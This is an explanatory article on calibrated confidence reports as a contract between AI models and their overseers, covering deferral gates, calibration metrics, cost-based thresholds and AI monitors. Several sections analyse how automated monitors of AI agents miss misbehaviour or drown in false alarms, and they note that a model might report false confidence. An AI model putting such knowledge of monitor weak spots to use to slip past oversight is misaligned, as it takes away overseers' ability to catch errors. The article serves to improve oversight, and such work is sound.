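# Calibrated confidence as a contract between AI models and their overseers

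## What a confidence report is and who acts on it

A confidence report is a number, given along with an AI model's output, that estimates the chance that the output is correct. Sometimes the model writes the number out ("Confidence: 90"), and sometimes software gets it from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. A person or another program can use the report to decide whether to use the output, check it, or pass the case to someone else.

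*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tests a confidence gate for brain MRI scans. A model that handles images as well as text sees one slice of a scan, answers whether it shows a tumor or other gross abnormality, and states its confidence from 0 to 100. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, the system accepts the answer and no clinician looks at the slice; otherwise, the slice goes to a clinician. The study used 3,888 slices from public datasets, some from patients treated for glioma (a type of brain tumor) and the rest from healthy volunteers, so nobody's care depended on the result. The weakness of such a gate is that a slice the model misreads at high confidence never reaches the clinician who could catch the mistake. One of the eight models, MedGemma-4B, missed more than half of the slices with lesions while stating an average confidence of 95 out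 of 100.

### Three overseers

The overseer is the person or system that acts on the confidence report. The MRI gate is a deferral policy, a rule that accepts an output when confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person or a stronger model. Insurers use such rules on paperwork. *From extraction to action* (Filcik, 2026) describes an insurer that uses Microsoft's document software, which gives each value extracted from a form a score between 0 and 1. The scores help decide which values staff review. Microsoft, which sells the software, reports that this saves nearly half of the review work. A separate model is trained to produce the scores, because language models tend to be overconfident about their own answers. The deferral policy works the same way whichever model produces the score.

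Deferral is different from abstention, where the model itself answers "I don't know". *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast model for small decisions, explains that the caller imposes deferral after the model has answered and can use any threshold, whereas the model has to learn abstention in training. A system can use both.

A monitor is an automated check that scores outputs or actions and flags some of them for inspection. Its score is often the probability that something has gone wrong, so a higher number means less confidence. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) had six commercial models estimate the probability of failure, such as a failed booking, for each of 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment leasing. By default, the services flag everything at 0.50 or above. Other monitors rank items instead of applying a threshold. Meta orders posts for its human moderators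 by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. The company has also used language models to remove posts from the review queue when it is "highly confident" that they break no rule, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A monitor used this way is a deferral policy, because its score determines which posts no person will review.

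The human reviewer reads the output and the confidence report together and decides how closely to check the output, with no binding threshold. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites research in which people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right answers that sound hesitant. An inaccurate confidence number therefore misdirects the reviewer's attention, even if the reviewer is able to spot the error.

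### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence reports can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the cases reported at confidence $p$ are correct, so that seven in ten answers marked 0.7 are right. Discrimination is how well the reports rank correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

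A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If an overseer has time to check only a fifth of the answers, these reports don't help them choose which ones to check.

The reverse also happens. Saha imagines a monitor that gives every failed log a score of 0.40 and every good log 0.10. The ranking is perfect, but the default threshold of 0.50 catches nothing, while a threshold of 0.30 catches every failure with no false alarms. This fault is easy to fix with some labelled cases to show where the threshold belongs. A lack of discrimination is a worse problem. Stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change their order, so, as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out, this kind of recalibration can't let a gate accept more cases at the same error rate. Gemma-4-12B, one of the models they tested, gave an average confidence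 of 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumor and 0.970 when it reported one that was not there.

An accurate model's confidence also doesn't necessarily discriminate between its right and wrong decisions. In *System Switch* (2026), fast models passed their least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. For the two most accurate of the fast models not trained on the task, this worked no better than passing on decisions at random.

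Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination should come first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less useful for deployment, because a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same AUROC. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want evaluators to put discrimination first. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 gets 25% of answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it must still withhold about 28% of them. Most published AUROC values for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

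The case for calibration rests on a different use of the number. If the number is calibrated, an overseer can set a threshold for acting on it based on the losses from each kind of mistake. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates this with an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain is a loss of 0.9. Carrying the umbrella is then the better choice whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Nobody knows the true chance, but someone with a calibrated forecast can apply the same cutoff to it, and no other rule based on the forecast alone does better.

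Which property matters more therefore depends on the overseer. A reviewer who reads "0.9" needs it to mean that the model is right nine times in ten. The same is true when someone has set a decision rule by weighing how bad each kind of error would be. A monitor that works down a ranked list needs only the order to be right. The order is also enough for a deferral policy whose owner picks the threshold from labelled cases, at least while new cases resemble those.

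### Ten answers worked by hand

Two summary scores appear in nearly every paper on the subject, and an invented example with ten answers shows how they behave. Two models each get eight of the ten right. The flat model reports 0.8 confidence on every answer. The two-level model reports 0.9 on five answers, all of which are right, and 0.7 on the other five, three of which are right.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
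|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Two-level | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Two-level | 0.7 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

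Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. The flat model has an ECE of 0, and the two-level model has an ECE of $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. The flat model therefore scores better, even though its confidence doesn't help an overseer tell which answers are more likely to be right.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For the flat model, the eight right answers contribute $0.2^2 = 0.04$ each and the two wrong ones $0.8^2 = 0.64$ each, which makes 1.60 in all, or 0.16 per answer. For the two-level model, the five answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the three right answers at 0.7 contribute 0.09 each and the two wrong ones 0.49 each, which makes 1.30, or 0.13 per answer. The two-level model therefore has the better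 Brier score, which reverses the earlier verdict. It also has the higher AUROC. Of the 16 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, it gives the right answer higher confidence in ten and the same confidence in six. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is $13/16 \approx 0.81$, against 0.5 for the flat model.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten of the two-level model's answers go into a single bin, the average confidence and the share right are both 0.8, and the ECE falls from 0.1 to 0 even though the model hasn't changed. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning rule. It is also hard to interpret when the sample is small. A model whose answers at 0.9 confidence are right nine times in ten will get five out of five about 59% of the time, so the gap of 0.1 in the table's second row could easily be luck.

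The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, and a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes its three terms: one for miscalibration, one for how far the report separates easy cases from hard ones, and one that depends only on how often the model is right. For the two-level model the sum is $0.01 - 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.13$. For the flat model it is $0 - 0 + 0.16 = 0.16$. The last term shrinks as accuracy rises, so a model that is right 98% of the time and always reports 0.98 has an excellent Brier score of about 0.02 but no discrimination. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice. On a test of hateful content, a model called Laya had a competitive Brier score, but its confidence only weakly distinguished its right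 answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

### What a threshold buys

Once a deferral policy has a threshold $\tau$, two numbers describe it. The acceptance rate $A$ is the share of cases that it accepts without review. Selective risk $R$ is the error rate among those accepted cases. Out of $n$ cases, let $k(\tau)$ be the number with confidence of at least $\tau$, and $w(\tau)$ the number of those that the model gets wrong:

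$$A(\tau) = \frac{k(\tau)}{n}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{w(\tau)}{k(\tau)}$$

In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.9 lets the two-level model handle half of the cases with no errors. With the flat model, the overseer can only accept everything at 20% risk or accept nothing.

Selective risk and acceptance rate are of little use separately. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), on a system that classifies defects in industrial surfaces, reports a selective risk of zero at a threshold of 0.90. The system accepted 33 of 270 test images (12%) and sent the other 237 to people. The classifier had made two errors in the whole set, so people would have reviewed 237 images to find them. In the MRI test, no threshold gave any of the eight models a selective risk of 5% or less on the glioma patients' slices, even with the outcomes known in advance. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices,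 and no other model could keep more than 2.5%.

The papers call the acceptance rate "coverage", a word that also has an unrelated meaning. In conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible answers instead of one, coverage is the probability that the set contains the right answer. Lin and colleagues use both meanings in a single table of metrics. A figure of 90% coverage may therefore mean that a system accepts nine cases in ten or that its sets contain the right answer nine times in ten. "Set coverage" is a safer name for the conformal quantity.

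Most of these ideas are older than language models. Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to decide, and formalized the tradeoff between errors and refusals. Today's threshold rules descend from that work. The definition of calibration matches the one A. P. Dawid used for a well-calibrated forecaster in 1982. In 1983 Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg separated calibration from refinement, which explains how a forecaster who gives nearly the same number every time can be useless even when calibrated.

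### Why the number needs a contract

Programs now receive confidence reports as ordinary data, like a date or a price. In *Release*, Willison (2026) sent a photograph to OpenAI's Decisions API, a service for questions with a limited range of answers, and asked whether the picture contained any mammals. The API returned a one-line record with a field named "probability" set to 0.0. Another program could act on that value immediately, but the field alone doesn't show how often a 0.0 is wrong, or for what kinds of pictures.

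A contract is a written statement that supplies what the field lacks. It has five parts, and the first is a guarantee that someone could check, such as "At most 5% of accepted answers are wrong." "The model is highly confident" is too vague to check.

The next part of a confidence report is the population, meaning the cases for which the guarantee holds. In the MRI test, InternVL2.5-8B was right on 95.7% of slices from healthy volunteers, so it met a 5% error limit there without deferring any cases. On slices from glioma patients that contained lesions, it detected them in 42%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% limit on the volunteers but detected lesions in 4% of those glioma slices. A hospital that validated its gate on healthy brains would have chosen two of the models that miss the most tumors. Because calibration is an average, a model can also be calibrated for a population and still be wrong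 about a group within it. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a risk score that is calibrated for patients overall but wrong for the few with a particular medical history.

Assumptions are the conditions under which past results carry over to new cases. Typical ones are that the model and its prompt stay the same, that new cases resemble the labelled ones, and that the model gains nothing by reporting a false number.

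The contract also needs evidence, which is scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The buyer therefore usually has to produce the evidence, and a small sample can make a model look more accurate than it is. If the defect classifier's true error rate on accepted images were 5%, a run of 33 would still contain no mistakes about 18% of the time. The evidence must also come from cases that were not used to choose the threshold. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues chose theirs after seeing the outcomes, so they treat the 24.4% as the best result in their sample, not as a guarantee for new scans. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, separates choosing the threshold from testing it for this reason. It also measures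 what happens to deferred cases, since a person who reviews them badly can undo the benefit of deferring.

The fifth part is the consequence of breach, or what the overseer does when the guarantee fails. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* describes some of the options. After deciding that its automated moderation made too many mistakes, the company audited the systems and switched off the worst ones while it worked on them. It also raised the confidence thresholds for removing a post and, in some cases, required several layers of review before removal. Meta reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half. Meta took these steps after the errors had accumulated, whereas a contract would specify them in advance, along with the error rate that triggers them and the person who has to act.

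## Specifying the guarantee each overseer needs

An invented case with invented figures makes it easy to measure how overseers' needs differ. Suppose an insurer has a language model draft 10,000 claim decisions a month. Accepting a wrong draft without review costs the insurer 50 units of currency, and each review costs 5. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers never make mistakes.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

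If a draft has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $50(1-p)$ on average, while a review always costs 5. The insurer should accept when

$$50(1-p) < 5, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.9.$$

At 0.9 one draft in ten is wrong, so the average loss from accepting is exactly the price of a review. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the general formula, which goes back to Charles Elkan's work of 2001:

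$$t^{*} = \frac{U_{00}-U_{10}}{U_{00}-U_{10}+U_{11}-U_{01}}$$

Here $U_{ij}$ is the value of taking action $i$ when the truth is $j$. In the claims case, action 1 means accepting the draft and truth 1 means the draft is correct, so $U_{11}=0$, $U_{10}=-50$ and $U_{00}=U_{01}=-5$. The threshold is then $45/50 = 0.9$, as before.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they get a fraction $h$ of decisions wrong, and each mistake also costs 50, the expected cost of a review is $5+50h$. The insurer should then accept when $p > 0.9 - h$. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.85. The formula assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on all claims. They may well do worse on claims that are also hard for the model, so the insurer should measure $h$ on claims near the threshold.

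The same reasoning applies when the second opinion comes from a stronger model that also errs. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, if a small model's risk of error falls as its confidence rises, the best policy uses one threshold for each class of answer. Separate thresholds matter when some mistakes cost more than others. If wrongly refusing a claim cost 200 instead of 50, the insurer should accept a drafted refusal only when confidence is above $1 - 5/200 = 0.975$, while the threshold for a drafted payment would stay at 0.9.

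Cost-derived thresholds are easy to update. If the cost of a review rose to 8, the insurer could calculate the new threshold, 0.84, without any new labelled claims. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) relies on this property for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask a question or refuse. Calibrated probabilities work with any table of losses, so *CATWAY* uses calibration, rather than set coverage, to link the language model to the decision rule.

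### A cost rule is not an error budget

Suppose the claims model reports only three levels of confidence, and that all three are calibrated.

| Confidence | Claims | Wrong drafts | Average cost of accepting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 0.92 | 2,000 | 160 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | 600 | 15 |

The cost rule accepts the top two bands. The 220 errors cost 11,000 and the 2,000 reviews cost 10,000, for a monthly bill of 21,000. Accepting everything would cost 41,000 and reviewing everything 50,000.

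Many owners would rather set an error budget, such as "at most 5% of accepted claims are wrong", but this can lead to different decisions from the cost rule. The cost rule has a selective risk of 2.75%, so a policy that accepts as many claims as a 5% budget allows would take another 720 from the 0.70 band. Each of these costs 15 to accept and 5 to review, so accepting them adds 7,200 to the total cost. A 1% budget also wastes money, because it rules out the whole 0.92 band and the insurer then spends 5 on each review to avoid an average loss of 4. A budget makes most sense when nobody can put a price on an error, or when a regulator has set the limit.

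The two policies also fail under different faults. Suppose that only 95% of the claims at 0.99 are right. Accepting one then costs 2.5 on average, which is still less than a review, so the cost rule makes the same decisions and they are still the best ones. But errors among accepted claims rise from 220 to 460, or 5.75%, which exceeds the 5% budget.

Suppose instead that the fault is in the 0.92 band, where only 88% of drafts are right. Selective risk is 3.75%, well within the budget. However, the cost rule accepts 2,000 claims at an average cost of 6 each, when reviewing them would cost 5 each.

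A cost rule needs the probability to be accurate at the threshold, or at least on the right side of it, while an error budget needs a bound on the average error above the threshold. The owner can choose the threshold by counting mistakes in labelled claims. Because that count comes from a sample, the risk budget $\alpha$ must be paired with a failure probability $\delta$, the chance that the certificate is wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes its deferral policy's error rate on a test set from the true error rate, which the certificate has to bound.

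An error budget must also specify which errors it counts and what total it divides them by. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), on text classification, limits the fraction of all inputs that receive a wrong automatic label. By that measure, the 220 errors in the claims case are 2.2% of all claims, rather than 2.75% of the automated ones. *Optimal Model Activation Policies* also counts the stronger model's mistakes. If human reviewers, who take the stronger model's place in the claims case, got 5% of their 2,000 claims wrong, the total would be 320 errors, or 3.2% of all decisions. An insurer with a 3% limit would then meet it by either of the first two measures but not by the third.

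### Decision calibration

An overseer who trusts a confidence report wants to make good decisions with it and to know in advance roughly how much loss to expect from them. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combines these two aims in a property called decision calibration. Its motivating example is a company that sells one prediction model to many customers, such as hospitals, without knowing how much each customer would lose from a mistake.

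Let $\hat p$ be the prediction, $r$ a rule that turns a prediction into an action, and $\ell(y,a)$ the loss from action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The predictions are decision calibrated for a family of losses if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y, r(\hat p))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, r(\hat p))\big]$$

for every loss in the family and every rule that is optimal for one of those losses. $\hat Y$ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities, and $Y$ is the real one. Anyone can compute the left side before the outcomes are known.

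Two guarantees follow. First, if the overseer uses the rule that would be best if the predictions were true, its loss is no greater than under a rule designed for any other loss function in the family. Second, its actual loss equals the predicted loss. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call the first guarantee "no regrets" and the second "no surprises" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*.

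The faults in the claims case show that surprise and regret can differ. The insurer expects a bill of 21,000. If the 0.99 band is really at 0.95, the bill is 33,000. That is a surprise of 12,000 but no regret, because no other threshold would have made the bill smaller. If the 0.92 band is really at 0.88, the bill is 25,000, and reviewing that band would have reduced it to 23,000, so the insurer has a surprise of 4,000 and a regret of 2,000.

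Zhao and colleagues also showed that ordinary calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for one simple family of losses, in which a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and "I don't know" has a fixed loss $\beta$. The claims case belongs to this family, since dividing its costs by 50 gives $\beta = 0.1$, so ordinary calibration is enough. But if wrong refusals cost more than wrong payments, the case no longer belongs to the family, and the insurer needs confidence that is calibrated separately for each kind of draft.

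A guarantee for every possible loss would be better still, but the data needed to check it grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by limiting the number of actions an overseer can choose from. Most overseers have only two or three, and the number of labelled cases needed then grows much more slowly.

One test of the method used photographs of skin lesions. A classifier sorted the lesions into seven conditions with about 90% accuracy, and a hypothetical hospital used its probabilities to decide whether to treat each patient. The hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the predictions implied. After recalibration, the actual and predicted losses nearly matched. The guarantee applies to the hospital's loss across many patients and doesn't cover any single patient.

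Some overseers need predictions only to rank cases by risk. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, discuss a system in Wisconsin schools that predicts each student's chance of graduating on time, which officials use to sort students into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. The average prediction in a category didn't match its graduation rate, but students in the high-risk category did graduate least often. That ordering is enough for an official deciding whom to help first, though not for one who has to estimate how many students will drop out.

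### Calibration decision loss

Real predictions are never perfectly calibrated, so an overseer needs to know how much the remaining error matters. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure it in lost payoff. Let $U(a,y)$ be the payoff from action $a$ under outcome $y$, let $a^{*}(p)$ be the best action if $p$ is the true probability, and let $q(p)$ be the share of cases reported at $p$ that turn out to be right. Over $T$ cases, the loss for one decision task is

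$$L_U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[U\big(a^{*}(q(p_t)),y_t\big)-U\big(a^{*}(p_t),y_t\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{CDL}=\sup_{U} L_U.$$

$L_U$ is what the overseer would gain by replacing each reported number with the true rate of the outcome when that number is reported. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such gain over all tasks whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the CDL is small, $L_U$ is therefore small for every overseer who trusts the number and has payoffs in that range, even if the vendor doesn't know what those payoffs are.

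Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that when there are only two actions, a case adds nothing to the loss if the reported number and the true rate lead to the same action. Otherwise it adds $|q(p)-t^{*}|$ multiplied by the denominator of the threshold formula, which is 50 in the claims example. Reporting 0.92 when the true rate is 0.88 therefore loses $50 \times 0.02 = 1$ per claim. Reporting 0.99 when the true rate is 0.95 loses nothing.

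In Hu and Wu's example, half of the rain forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but it rains on 20% and 80% of those days, respectively. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2, which is very poor. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 0.5 or above still loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change what they do on any day. A more cautious person with a cutoff of 0.3 does lose, because they carry an umbrella on days with only a 20% chance of rain.

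### Why a low ECE is not enough

Hu and Wu prove that $\mathrm{ECE}^2 \le \mathrm{CDL} \le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$, so a low ECE limits the loss, but the limit can be too high to be useful. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a test of fast decision models inside AI agents, measured an ECE of 2.6% for a model called Cygnet and 19.1% for a version of Gemma. With 10,000 claims and stakes of 50, even Cygnet's low ECE guarantees only that miscalibration costs at most $2 \times 0.026 \times 50 \times 10{,}000 = 26{,}000$ a month, which is more than the insurer's whole bill of 21,000 under calibrated reports.

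ECE also doesn't depend on where on the confidence scale the errors fall. In the claims case, the fault in the 0.92 band produces an ECE of only 0.008 but costs 2,000 a month in bad decisions, while the fault in the 0.99 band produces an ECE of 0.024 and costs nothing. If two vendors each had one of these faults, an insurer choosing by ECE would pick the one whose fault leads to bad decisions.

A deeper problem is that nobody can observe the true ECE, and the bins used to estimate it can hide the error that matters. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, construct an extreme example, shown here with illustrative numbers. A model is right 75% of the time and reports 0.74 whenever it is right and 0.76 whenever it is wrong. In a bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the average confidence is 0.745 and the share right is 0.75, so the measured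 ECE is 0.005, but the true ECE is 0.385. A threshold of 0.75 accepts every wrong answer and rejects every right one.

More data doesn't always solve this. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu et al., 2026) considers perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts in a sample are identical, so someone could replace each one with its actual outcome in hindsight and appear to gain a lot. The measured decision loss therefore stays at 1/9 or more however large the sample, although the true loss is zero.

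Research since 2025 has found ways around the problem, each of which gives something up:

- Rossellini and colleagues check calibration over intervals of confidence instead of at single values. Their measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, is the largest value of $|\mathbb{E}[(Y-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p\in I\}]|$ over all intervals $I$. An ordinary sample is enough to estimate it. Twice its value limits the loss compared with the best correction that keeps reports in the same order. In the 0.74/0.76 example, the interval above 0.75 holds a quarter of the cases, all of them wrong, and gives an error of 0.19.
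- Gopalan and colleagues work out which kinds of correction an auditor can test against. Order-preserving corrections are testable with a reasonable amount of data. If the auditor has to consider every smooth correction, no finite sample is enough.
- Bairaktari and colleagues keep all corrections in play but ask the overseer to round the reports before acting on them. Their new measure then covers every decision task and is still possible to estimate.

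The restriction to order-preserving corrections seems mild. As Rossellini and colleagues point out, nobody takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Rounding is also easy to write into a contract, since it concerns only the overseer's own software.

For an insurer with a single threshold of 0.9, the most useful audit covers only claims with confidence just above or just below it. The auditor should label these claims and check whether more than 90% of the upper group and fewer than 90% of the lower group are right. With 700 labelled claims in a band, the standard error is about one percentage point, so even this narrow audit takes some work.

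### Choosing between imperfect models

A buyer often has to choose between two models that are both miscalibrated. CDL can't show which is better, because it compares a model only with a corrected version of itself. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines an informativeness gap, the largest payoff advantage that one predictor has over another across all decision tasks of a standard size.

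In their example, it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance and is perfectly calibrated. On 99% of days, another gives either 0% or 100% and is always right. On the remaining days, it gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. The second forecaster is miscalibrated but at least as good as the first for every possible decision, and usually far better.

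*Chinese Decision* (2026) describes a family of three language models that make decisions in a single pass. The largest had a higher expected calibration error than the other two but was the best for threshold-based deferral. When each model withheld the 20% of hard decisions it was least confident about, the largest was right on 94.72% of the rest, compared with 93.24% and 92.53% for the others. The paper still advises setting the threshold on labelled data from the application itself.

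### When the average hides two groups

Suppose the claims model gives its drafts for 2,000 claims a confidence of 0.9, and 90% of the drafts are right. The reported confidence passes a calibration check over all 2,000. But half of the claims are for broken windscreens, where 98% of the drafts are right, and the other half are for injuries, where 82% are right.

Accepting a windscreen claim costs 1 on average and accepting an injury claim costs 9. An insurer that sees only the 0.9 pays 10,000 whether it accepts all 2,000 claims or reviews them all. Accepting the windscreen claims and reviewing the injury claims would cost 6,000. Accepting the whole band also gives injured customers wrong decisions nine times as often as it does customers with broken windscreens.

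Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this spread of true rates behind a single reported number the grouping loss. Recalibration can't remove it, because any correction based only on the number treats both groups alike. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) makes the same criticism of standard recalibration methods. It finds that a language model's internal representation of the input can reveal regions of overconfidence and underconfidence that aggregate checks miss.

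The remedy is multicalibration, which requires the reports to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when groups overlap. If medicine is on the list, the reports have to be right on average across medical questions, and good results on other topics can't make up for bad ones there. Gopalan and Hu describe multicalibration as a strengthening of calibration, and *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models.

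Guaranteeing the same accuracy for every group can require much more human review for some groups than for others. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, a single threshold for all languages overshot its 90% target in well-resourced languages and fell short in hard ones. Separate thresholds, each set from that language's own labelled examples, met the target in every language, but the share of texts sent to people varied widely between languages. This variation is arguably a benefit because it shows how much human review the hard languages need, which the single threshold had hidden.

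No contract can list every group. For a cost rule, the groups that matter most are those on opposite sides of the threshold. If windscreen drafts were right 98% of the time and injury drafts 94%, the insurer should accept both, so separating them wouldn't save anything. Human reviewers need a guarantee that covers more groups, because they see the claim as well as the number. A reviewer who knows that a claim is for an injury will read "0.9" as the chance that a draft for an injury claim is right, so the number should be accurate for each kind of case that reviewers can tell apart.

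### Monitors and rare problems

The right guarantee for a monitor depends on whether the number of inspections or the alarm level is fixed. Suppose the insurer's auditors can open 200 accepted claims a month. They only need a ranking that puts the worst claims at the top, although they can't use it to work out how many bad claims remain unopened.

*ReDAct* (2026) sets a threshold this way for AI agents. A small model runs the agent and hands a step to a large model when its uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The threshold is chosen to give about the intended number of handovers per episode, so the uncertainty scores don't have to be probabilities.

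A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed level, such as a 50% chance of error, needs calibration. The version of Gemma in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* had an average confidence of 98% but was right 79% of the time, so a rule that escalates doubtful cases would rarely have fired. Another model, Clef, had an average confidence of 66% and was right 76% of the time, so the rule would have sent too many cases to a person.

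Rare problems make alarms harder to interpret. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores monitors by their miss rate, the share of misbehavior that they fail to flag, and their false alarm rate, the share of harmless behavior that they flag by mistake. Neither figure depends on how common misbehavior is. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on it heavily. If $\pi$ is the share of actions that are bad, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

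$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Here are the results for a monitor that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, over 10,000 actions.

| Share of actions that are bad | Bad actions | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. If an inspection costs 5 and each bad action caught saves 50, as in the claims case, inspecting flagged actions pays off when precision is above 10%. The monitor is therefore worth having when 1% of actions are bad, but not when 0.1% are. To reach even 50% precision at that lower rate, it would need a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

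Many benchmarks resemble the first row. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from early, innocent-looking steps that an AI agent will go on to do something unethical. It pairs each unethical sequence of actions with an ethical one for the same task, and scores monitors by F1, which combines precision with the share of bad cases caught. Because half the cases are bad, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, got that same score in all five subject areas, while the best of the three specialized safety models averaged 0.261. If only 1% of cases were bad, flagging everything would score 0.02.

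Calibrated scores also depend on the base rate. Suppose a monitor's score of 0.9 is accurate on a test set where half the cases are bad. If only 1% are bad in deployment, and the cases are otherwise similar, the same score corresponds to about an 8% probability that a case is bad. The ranking of cases stays the same, so auditors with a fixed number of inspections can ignore the change, but anyone using a fixed alarm threshold has to correct for it.

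### Steps and whole tasks

A guarantee also needs a unit, such as a single step or a whole task. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole task goes right with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. For 99% reliability on the task, each step would have to be right about 99.95% of the time.

Errors are seldom independent. One misread document can cause errors in every later step, concentrating the errors in a few tasks. With 99% accuracy per step, the share of 20-step tasks without an error can be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors fall in the same task, to 99%, if every task with an error fails at all 20 steps. Oversight can also create dependence. *ReDAct* found that once the large model has taken over a step, the small model's uncertainty scores on later steps follow a different pattern from the one used to set the threshold.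 Because per-step accuracy doesn't determine how many tasks are free of errors, the owner has to measure whole tasks.

The same problem arises with forms like those at Filcik's insurer, where each value has its own score. In the claims case, if a decision depended on ten such values, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the probability that all ten were right would be 0.904, just above the threshold. An eleventh value would lower this to 0.895, and the claim should go to a reviewer even though each value has a high score.

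False alarms add up too. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless 20-step tasks.

### Matching guarantees to overseers

| Overseer | Decision | Guarantee needed | Insufficient substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral policy with known costs | Accept a case or pay for a review | Confidence on the correct side of the threshold, including within groups that the threshold would separate | A low ECE over all cases |
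| Deferral policy with an error budget | How many cases to accept | An upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases, with a stated denominator | Good calibration at the threshold |
| Monitor with a fixed number of inspections | Which cases to open | Bad cases ranked near the top | Calibrated scores |
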